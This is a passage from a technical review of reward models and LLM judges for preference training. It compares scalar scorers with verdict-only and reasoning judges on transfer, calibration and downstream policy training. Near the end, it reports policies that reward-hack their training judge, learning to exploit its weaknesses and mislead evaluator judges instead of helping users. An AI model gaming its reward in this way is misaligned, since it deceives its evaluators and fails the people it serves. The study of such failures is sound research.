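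The verdict-only judge was comparable to the reasoning judge in Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. The clear difference was in Safety, where the reasoning judge scored 91.0% and PairRM, the best of the models without reasoning, scored 81.8%. UltraFeedback's general instructions probably teach a judge little about refusals, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and reasoning may have helped the judge use that earlier training. Reasoning gave the judge no lead in mathematics and code, where it usually helps most, perhaps because the answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs differ in format, which lets a judge do well without checking the mathematics.

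### A text verdict without reasoning

GRAM outputs only the letter A or B, though it is sometimes grouped with the reasoning judges. Its experiments therefore show how well a text verdict works without written reasoning.

Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a scalar scorer and a verdict-only judge on the same part of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of public preference data. The scorer did better on 1,000 test pairs from the same collection, but the judge did better on about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench. The table shows their fuller results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in per cent. Like RewardBench, HHH-Alignment is an unfamiliar test, with comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The regularised scorer's training also included the ordinary loss for generating text.

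| Test | Scalar scorer | Regularised scalar scorer | Verdict-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 69.3 | 72.7 | 66.8 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 80.7 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 73.5 | 74.3 | 79.3 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 74.9 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.4 |
| RewardBench, average | 74.1 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| HHH-Alignment, average | 76.0 | 79.7 | 80.3 |

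The verdict-only judge beat the plain scorer in every RewardBench category, by 4.7 to 7.9 points. It trailed by 2.5 points on familiar pairs, but this result is less certain because the gap is only 25 of the 1,000 pairs. Still, when the models had 3 billion parameters, the judge similarly trailed by 3.0 points on familiar pairs and led by 6.0 on RewardBench.

Wang, Gan and colleagues think a scalar scorer overfits because its loss gives a strong signal for a simple mapping from an answer to a score. They argue that the verdict-only judge generalises more because it has the harder, noisier task of processing an instruction and two answers in one text.

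Results from the regularised scorer support the idea that the new scoring layer, or the way its training changes the rest of the network, causes some of the damage. At 8 billion parameters, keeping the text-generation loss recovered over half of the gap on RewardBench and most of it on HHH-Alignment. At 3 billion, though, it lowered RewardBench accuracy from 72.8% to 71.2%. *Diffusion Reward Models* also points to the scoring layer. With the same base model and data, a scoring head that represents a whole distribution of rewards did better on average than the usual kind, again without written reasoning.

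The finished GRAM model reached 85.1% on RewardBench, mainly because of an extra training stage in which it learned, before seeing any labels, to generate pairs of answers to the same prompts. Unlabelled text alone can also make a domain more familiar to a judge. When Wang, Gan and colleagues adapted GRAM to judging summaries with 5,000 labelled pairs, its accuracy was 56.5% without the extra stage, 67.4% when the stage contained no summaries and 74.7% when it consisted of summaries.

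### Adding reasoning to a verdict-only judge

The follow-up, *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025), adds a reasoning judge to this kind of comparison. All three models in the table started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same million labelled pairs. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Scalar scorer | Verdict-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 70.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
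| RM-Bench, mathematics | 78.3 | 81.1 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench, code | 70.1 | 72.5 | 80.6 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 85.4 | 88.6 | 96.2 |
| RM-Bench, average | 76.0 | 79.2 | 85.7 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 88.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 67.1 | 69.4 | 83.7 |

On RM-Bench, the reasoning judge scored 9.7 points higher than the scalar scorer. The text verdict accounts for 3.2 of those points, and the other 6.5 came with the reasoning. The gain from reasoning did not depend on voting in this experiment, since a vote over 16 chains added only 0.4 points.

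However, some of the 6.5 points may come from data rather than reasoning. The reasoning judge also learned from 1.5 million pairs without human labels and from the 40,500 comparisons with written human feedback in HelpSteer3. It learned to imitate justifications written by another model, Qwen3 14B. Wang, Mu and colleagues did not give the verdict-only judge the extra pairs.

The gains by category still look much like those in tests on familiar material. Reasoning added about 8 points in mathematics and code but 1.2 in chat. The gain in safety is doubtful because, with the 3-billion-parameter base model, the reasoning judge scored 95.5% and the verdict-only judge scored 95.9%.

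Reasoning contributed almost nothing to GRAM-R²'s strength with facts, and the Stack Exchange text in the additional data didn't contribute much either. On knowledge questions, the scalar scorer reached 88.2% and the verdict-only judge 90.8%. These scores are so high for an 8B model that some of the shared training data may closely resemble the test questions.

### From mathematics to chat

A harder test of transfer is to train a judge on one kind of task and use it on another. Mahan and colleagues trained judges on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, code and logic problems with multi-step solutions. They then split RewardBench into its Reasoning category and all other categories. Scores are percentages, and those for the generative judges come from votes over 32 samples.

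| Judge | UltraInteract | RewardBench, Reasoning | RewardBench, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Scalar scorer | about 94 | below 50 | – |
| Verdict-only judge | about 94 | 70.8 | – |
| Reasoning judge, trained with DPO | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

The scalar scorer was excellent on UltraInteract but worse than guessing on other mathematics and code. Guessing would have got about half of the pairs right, so a lower score means the scorer had learned some cue that tended to favor the wrong response in the new pairs. One possible cue is the format of the final answer. This result is the clearest sign in these experiments that a scalar scorer can rely on surface features of its training data.

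The reasoning judge scored about 4 points lower than the verdict-only judge on familiar problems but 16 points higher on new ones. Voting is unlikely to explain that lead, since it added only 4.8 points on RewardBench as a whole in the final round. Reasoning itself seems to have helped the judge apply what it had learned to new problems.

The improvement did not carry over to chat and safety, where the reasoning judge scored 3 points below the untrained model, although Mahan and colleagues report that models without reasoning also had trouble with these categories. Sun and colleagues' judge likewise became worse at predicting human votes after training on mathematics alone.

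*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) offers some evidence for the opposite view, though not from reward models. It trained models on mathematics to debate other models, then tested them on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. These models did clearly better than models trained on mathematics with DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, though the improvement on summarising news was smaller. Both groups of models reason, so the result shows that one way of training on mathematics transfers better than another, but not what reasoning adds to an immediate verdict.

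*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares generative and scalar critics, models that estimate during training how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed. After training on one set of mathematics problems, the generative critic had a slightly smaller squared error than the scalar critic on that set. Its advantage grew as the test problems became less like the training data, and on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems, its error was less than half the scalar critic's. AIME24 is still mathematics, so this is mainly evidence of transfer to harder problems.

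*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) has the most suitable design for studying transfer. It keeps the training method fixed, varies the type of prompt and the type of reward separately, and measures transfer in both directions between checkable and open-ended tasks. But it trains policies rather than judges. Using the same design with judges would directly test whether reasoning learned on mathematics helps with chat, and vice versa.

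### Reasoning that transfers badly

Some reasoning judges transfer worse than a model with no training as a judge. Mahan and colleagues trained one on UltraFeedback, using explanations written by a model that had been told which answer was labelled better. With voting, the judge scored 73.2% on UltraFeedback, matching the DPO judge, but 69.5% on RewardBench. A version trained on UltraInteract scored 90.8% on that dataset and 58.2% on RewardBench, also with voting. RewardBench accuracy fell in every round of further training.

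Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations differed too much from what the judge would have written itself. It could reproduce them on familiar prompts, but on new prompts it wrote a different kind of explanation, which its training had not prepared it for.

Their other results only partly fit this idea. A judge that started from GPT-4's reasoning improved as expected, from 69.6% on RewardBench after the first round to 78.3% after two more rounds on its own reasoning. A judge that started from the reasoning of the larger Llama 3.1 70B instead fell from 77.1% to 63.4% as it learned from its own reasoning. Mahan and colleagues call this "somewhat worse generalization", but the loss of almost 14 points is larger than any advantage they found for reasoning on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback.

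GRAM-R² is another counterexample. It also learned from explanations by another model that knew the label, and it did well on RM-Bench. But Wang, Mu and colleagues used far more data and filtered their explanations. They sampled several for each pair and preferred those that were likely given that pair but unlikely in general, which removes stock phrases that could justify any verdict. The source of the reasoning alone therefore doesn't determine how well a judge will transfer.

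### Verifiers in fourteen subjects

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models across 14 subjects, including law and health. These models are verifiers, which assess solutions one at a time so that a system can choose the best one.

An outcome verifier reads the whole solution and estimates the probability that its final answer is right. A step verifier assesses each step, and a solution fails if any step is bad. Lee and colleagues built a scalar and a generative version of each, all from the same base model, and trained them on solutions to questions from MMLU-Pro.

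In mathematics, as in earlier research, the generative verifiers did better than the scalar ones, and the scalar step verifier beat the scalar outcome verifier. Across the 14 subjects, the two scalar verifiers did about equally well. The generative outcome verifier was the most reliable overall, and the generative step verifier was not competitive.

Errors in judging steps accumulate with the length of a solution. If a step verifier accepts each correct step 98% of the time, independently, the chance that it accepts a fully correct solution is

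- 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% for 5 steps,
- 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% for 20 steps,
- 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% for 50 steps.

Step verifiers also penalise solutions that contain a mistake and then correct it. Such solutions made up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human labels for each step, and the step verifiers did particularly badly on them.

Lee and colleagues back this up with a proof. If T is the number of steps, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a step verifier's score is at least

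(σ² − 2kρ) × T,

where σ² is the average variance of the error per step, and ρ limits how far errors within k steps of each other can cancel out. For outcome verifiers, they derive a limit that doesn't grow with T, but only by assuming that the variance of the error doesn't grow with T. The proof therefore doesn't establish that outcome verifiers cope with long solutions. The experiments are better evidence, and they are mixed. In subjects with longer solutions, the generative step verifier gave less improvement over a simple majority vote among the answers (a correlation of −0.61), but for the scalar step verifier the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

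The training data also put the generative step verifier at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues kept a written assessment only if its verdicts agreed with the labels, and an assessment of a long solution contains many verdicts that could disagree. This left the step verifier with 94,156 examples, mostly for shorter solutions, while the outcome verifier had 171,780. The step verifier's poor results may be due as much to this filter as to judging step by step.

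All 14 subjects were in the training data, so the main result shows that one verifier can cover many subjects but gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones. Three other tests come closer to measuring transfer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the generative outcome verifier again did best. On MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law), both generative verifiers clearly beat both scalar ones. These tests are only partly unfamiliar, though, because MMLU-Pro also has questions on science, health and law.

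Another experiment trained separate verifiers on each subject. The scalar verifiers did much worse than those trained on all subjects together, while the generative ones lost little and sometimes improved. Scalar verifiers apparently depend more on broad training data, which fits the idea that a new scoring layer has to learn everything from its examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* similarly found that changing the preference data affected the scalar scorer's results on mathematics far more than the reasoning judge's.

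These verifiers all assess one solution at a time, so the generative verifiers' lead can't come from comparing solutions side by side. But it could still come from something other than reasoning before the verdict. The generative verifiers learned from reasoning by QwQ-32B, a stronger model, while the scalar ones had only labels. Each generative score is also an average over 10 chains of thought. And Lee and colleagues did not train a generative verifier that gives its verdict immediately, so they can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of giving the verdict as text.

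Every model was trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. This could affect the ranking, since on creative writing, reinforcement learning improved reasoning judges far more than imitation did.

The generative outcome verifier took about 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as the scalar one, which took 0.0005 seconds. A router such as RACER, which still beat random switching on benchmarks unlike its training data, could reduce that time.

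### How unfamiliar the tests are

RewardBench is the usual test of transfer, but a weak one. In the GRAM experiments, the plain scalar scorer was more accurate on RewardBench (74.1%) than on pairs from its own training collection (69.3%). RewardBench has easier pairs or cleaner labels, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses outside its training data. Only differences between models on the same test are informative.

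The training sets resemble the benchmarks. UltraFeedback, like RewardBench's easy chat pairs, contains answers from models of very different ability. The training data for GRAM-R² included separate sets for code and safety, which are both categories in RM-Bench. These judges were therefore tested on familiar tasks, though the individual test pairs may have been new to them.

*RMGAP* tests reward models on prompts for which only one of four answer styles is suitable, so a model that always favours the same style will do badly. For example, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Ordinary preference data rarely contains such a test.

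Scalar scorers transferred well. The Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 got 70.0% of the pairs right, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger model prompted to rank the four answers, got 69.8%. When the benchmark's developers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the scalar scorer kept the same ranking of the four answers in 58.0% of cases, compared with 16.3% for the larger model.

The generative models in *RMGAP* had no training as judges, and their accuracy depended heavily on how they gave their verdict. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 66.8% in a version that acts as a verifier, 58.2% when it ranked all the answers and 43.8% when it scored each one separately. The last figure is below 50% partly because the benchmark counts ties as errors. Still, Skywork-Reward-V2's result shows that a scalar scorer trained on enough varied pairs can respond to a prompt's requirements, even when the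 right choice changes from one prompt to the next.

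## From accurate verdicts to useful training rewards

In reinforcement learning, the size of a reward affects how strongly training pushes the policy towards an answer, so correct verdicts alone are not enough. Reasoning could therefore make a judge's verdicts more accurate but its rewards less useful for training.

### Near ties and clear wins

GRPO, the algorithm that trained RM-R1, is also commonly used to train policies. It calculates each answer's advantage by standardising the rewards within a group of answers, so doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, but changing the relative gaps between rewards alters them.

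Suppose a policy writes four answers and a judge compares each with the same reference answer. The reward for each answer is the judge's probability that it is better than the reference. The table compares the probabilities a judge might give after reasoning with an ideal graded reward, which is the share of readers who prefer the answer to the reference.

| Answer | Share of readers | Advantage | Judge's probability | Advantage |
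|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Third | 0.45 | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | −1.41 | 0.01 | −1 |

All four verdicts agree with the majority of readers, so the judge's accuracy is 100%. But the second answer, a near tie with the reference, gets the same reward as the first, a clear win. Training also pushes the second and third answers in opposite directions at full strength, although readers barely distinguish them.

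Reasoning can make a judge overconfident because once a chain of thought has argued for one answer, the letter of that answer is almost certain to come next. Any doubt then shows up only as differences between chains. If the judge compared the same two answers many times, perhaps 55% of the chains would favour the second, and the average of their scores would be about right, but a single chain would give the second answer a probability of 0.99 or 0.01.

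Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found such extreme probabilities in a judge that reasons about one answer at a time. Its probability for a positive label was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%. The paper gives no comparable figures for a judge that doesn't reason, so these figures alone don't show that reasoning caused the extremes.

A single verdict loses the variation in people's ratings of an answer, so *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges to match the whole distribution of those ratings.

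### Scores with and without a chain of thought

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the same judges with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. Reasoning narrowed the spread of the verdict probabilities in every case they measured. When GPT-4o chose between two answers from RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1.

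They then tested whether the lost spread had contained useful information. Each judge scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 9, and they took the score as either the most likely number or the average weighted by probability. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The answers tie if the most likely score is used, since it is 7 for both, but their averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

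Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B gave both answers the same most likely score on 35% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the probability-weighted average of its possible scores was higher for the right answer 69% of the time, so the average contained useful information that the most likely score left out.

The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench with averaged scores, in per cent, without and then with reasoning.

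| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.3 → 97.1 | 79.8 → 75.2 | 89.7 → 90.3 | 88.0 → 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 → 89.0 | 58.8 → 58.6 | 80.8 → 73.0 | 81.9 → 70.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1 → 54.5 | 49.1 → 53.5 | 79.6 → 79.9 | 77.5 → 67.2 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 92.2 → 82.4 | 54.4 → 48.9 | 76.6 → 65.7 | 77.6 → 61.3 |

Across the four judges, reasoning lowered overall accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with averaged scores, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. Most of the loss therefore came from the scores becoming less fine-grained, and little came from the judges choosing worse scores.

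The losses in the Reasoning category may not contradict the gains that thinking brings in mathematics and code, because these judges wrote only a short explanation and saw one answer at a time. When Llama compared both answers in one prompt and named the better one, a chain of thought raised its accuracy in that category from 64.6% to 78.3%. The same kind of explanation can thus help a judge choose between two answers but make its separate scores less accurate. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate overall without an explanation, even when it compared answers directly (90.5% against 88.6%).

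Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning can remove information from a score, but they tested only one reasoning prompt for each format. They also trained no policies, so they did not measure how much this loss would reduce a policy's performance.

### Better rankings, similar policies

The experiments in *RRC* include policies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained scalar scorers and generative judges from the same Llama models on HelpSteer3. Only the generative judges' training included the annotators' written feedback. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the generative judge ranked answers much better than the scalar scorer on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

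They then used each reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO. For the generative judges, the reward was the probability that an answer beat the policy's most likely answer. The table shows results for policies that think before they answer, first with a 3B reward model and then with an 8B one. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use a language model to evaluate open-ended chat, while MATH-500 has checkable answers.

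| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar scorer | 30.5 / 33.2 | 48.7 / 49.8 | 42.6 / 42.0 |
| Generative judge, probability after reasoning | 31.4 / 35.8 | 50.2 / 48.3 | 44.8 / 41.2 |
| Generative judge, probability without reasoning | 32.4 / 35.1 | 51.7 / 50.1 | 43.0 / 43.6 |
| Generative judge, ranking the policy's answers | 36.4 / 38.7 | 55.6 / 56.6 | 45.6 / 46.4 |
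| Generative judge, ranking against fixed answers | 35.8 / 39.4 | 56.8 / 58.1 | 46.4 / 47.8 |

When the reasoning judge's verdict was expressed as a probability and used as the reward, it brought only small gains over the scalar scorer, and at 8B it did worse on both WildBench and MATH-500. Removing the reasoning improved the policy in four of the six comparisons, by at most 2.4 points. Used this way, the judge's reasoning gave no consistent benefit in either chat or mathematics.

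### Rewards from rankings

The remedy in *RRC* is to use a generative judge only for comparisons. In one version, the judge compares the policy's eight answers with each other, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins. Verdicts can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To resolve them, Wang, Zhu and colleagues have the judge vote several times on each pair and settle the most one-sided pairs first.

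In the earlier example, the four answers would win three, two, one and no comparisons, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are closer to the readers' preferences than the 1 and −1 from the judge's probabilities. Win counts only partly reflect how much better one answer is than another, although the paper claims that they do. If the verdicts are consistent and have no ties, the rewards rise in equal steps, however much neighbouring answers differ.

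The other version compares each answer with a fixed set of "anchors", answers written in advance by a reference policy. Two answers of similar quality will tend to beat the same anchors and earn similar rewards, so the rewards can better reflect how much answers differ in quality. The paper presents this version as needing less computation, but that depends on how many answers and anchors are used. Comparing eight answers with one another takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each of them with eight anchors takes 64. Wang, Zhu and colleagues still report that training took less time with anchors, 10.6 hours against 13.2, partly because they prepared the anchors beforehand.

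Both ranking versions query the judge more often than the probability method does, so the team also gave the 3B probability method as many queries as the rankings used. With majority voting, it reached 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.2 on MATH-500. Ranking the policy's own answers still scored 3.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat, but only 0.4 points higher on MATH-500, a difference of two problems.

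Averaging the probabilities from several chains did worse than majority voting, scoring 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2. This is surprising if lost gradation is the main problem, because averaging should restore some of it. Rankings may also help because they compare the policy's answers with several others instead of a single reference.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues do not report training a policy on rankings from a scalar scorer, which would need no extra judging, or from a judge that gives only verdicts. These controls would help show whether policies can get the benefit of ranking without any written reasoning.

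### Policies trained against a gold-standard judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a much larger difference between judges with and without reasoning. They studied general instructions, whose answers no program can check. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, as the "gold-standard" judge in place of human raters. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges and to evaluate the policies trained with those judges.

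The judges without reasoning learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's chains of thought and then trained with reinforcement learning. The policy's reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. With ten possible scores, even a judge that puts all its probability on one score can separate an excellent answer from a mediocre one, which a choice between two letters can't do.

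Before training, most of the Qwen3 models agreed more closely with the gold-standard judge when they reasoned. Training made this advantage much smaller for scores but hardly changed it for pairs of answers, where reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy from 79.8% to 85.0% before training and from 90.0% to 94.8% after it.

The judges' agreement poorly predicted how the policies turned out. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

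| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Declined as training went on |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Declined |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Declined |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold-standard judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but it was worse to train against. Policies trained against it earned higher and higher rewards from it while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell, a problem known as reward hacking. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

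A static test can miss this because it uses answers that already exist. Training rewards the policy for producing answers its judge overrates, so a mistake that is rare in the test set can become common in the policy's answers.

Reasoning alone was not enough to produce high-scoring policies. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated the gold-standard judge's chains of thought led to high scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained 8B judges on low-, medium- and high-effort chains, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Agreement rose with effort, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the high-effort judge produced the best policies on average.

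However, high scores from the gold-standard judge did not mean the answers were good. Inspection showed that the most successful policy had learned to exploit weaknesses in its training judge instead of helping the user, and its outputs also misled the gold-standard judge and a public benchmark's judge.

Despite its scores, the study therefore supports only the conclusion that a judge that imitates another model's reasoning can train a policy to produce answers that model scores highly, perhaps partly because the judge inherits the model's weaknesses. It seems that people would not prefer those answers. *RRC* also relies on language models to evaluate chat, so its gains there are less certain than a gain of the same size in mathematics. Liu, Yu and colleagues give the gold-standard scores for all instructions together, so we can't tell from their results whether the advantage of reasoning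 judges differs by task.

### Training pairs and the best of ten answers

Some uses of a judge need no graded reward. In DPO training, for example, the judge only picks the better and the worse answer for each training pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Mix-GRM in this role against four other generative judges. The table compares each judge's average accuracy on five reward benchmarks with the results of the policy trained on its choices, all in per cent. Instruction following is the average win rate on two chat benchmarks, and mathematics is the average accuracy on four test sets.

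| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Policy, instruction following | Policy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 5.3 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 16B | 65.2 | 11.1 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, Qwen 2.5 base | 70.1 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| RubricRM 8B | 74.7 | 10.5 | 45.9 |
| FARE 8B | 75.9 | 12.0 | 45.8 |
| Mix-GRM 8B | 79.4 | 12.1 | 46.4 |

Mix-GRM led in both areas, but its lead was much smaller in the trained policies than in accuracy. It was 14.2 points more accurate than DeepSeek-GRM, while its policy was only 1.0 point better at following instructions and 0.8 points better at mathematics. The order of the judges also changed in instruction following, where RubricRM produced a weaker policy than RM-R1 despite being more accurate. DPO more than doubled the win rate with four of the five judges and nearly doubled it with RubricRM, so training on preference pairs mattered far more than which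 of these judges chose them.

The choice of judge mattered much more for selecting finished answers than for DPO training. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten solutions to each MATH problem and the judge picked one, Mix-GRM's picks were right 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for RM-R1 and 35.2% for FARE. After DPO, the policies trained with these three judges scored within 0.6 points of each other on MATH. This is probably because selection uses the judge's verdict directly, whereas a policy trained on better preference pairs still has to solve new problems itself.

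Mix-GRM also made the best selections on a second mathematics set and two coding sets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not run the selection test on instruction following, where a judge has no solution to check the ten answers against. The DPO comparison also includes no scalar scorer or verdict-only judge, so it can't show how much of Mix-GRM's small lead depends on written reasoning.
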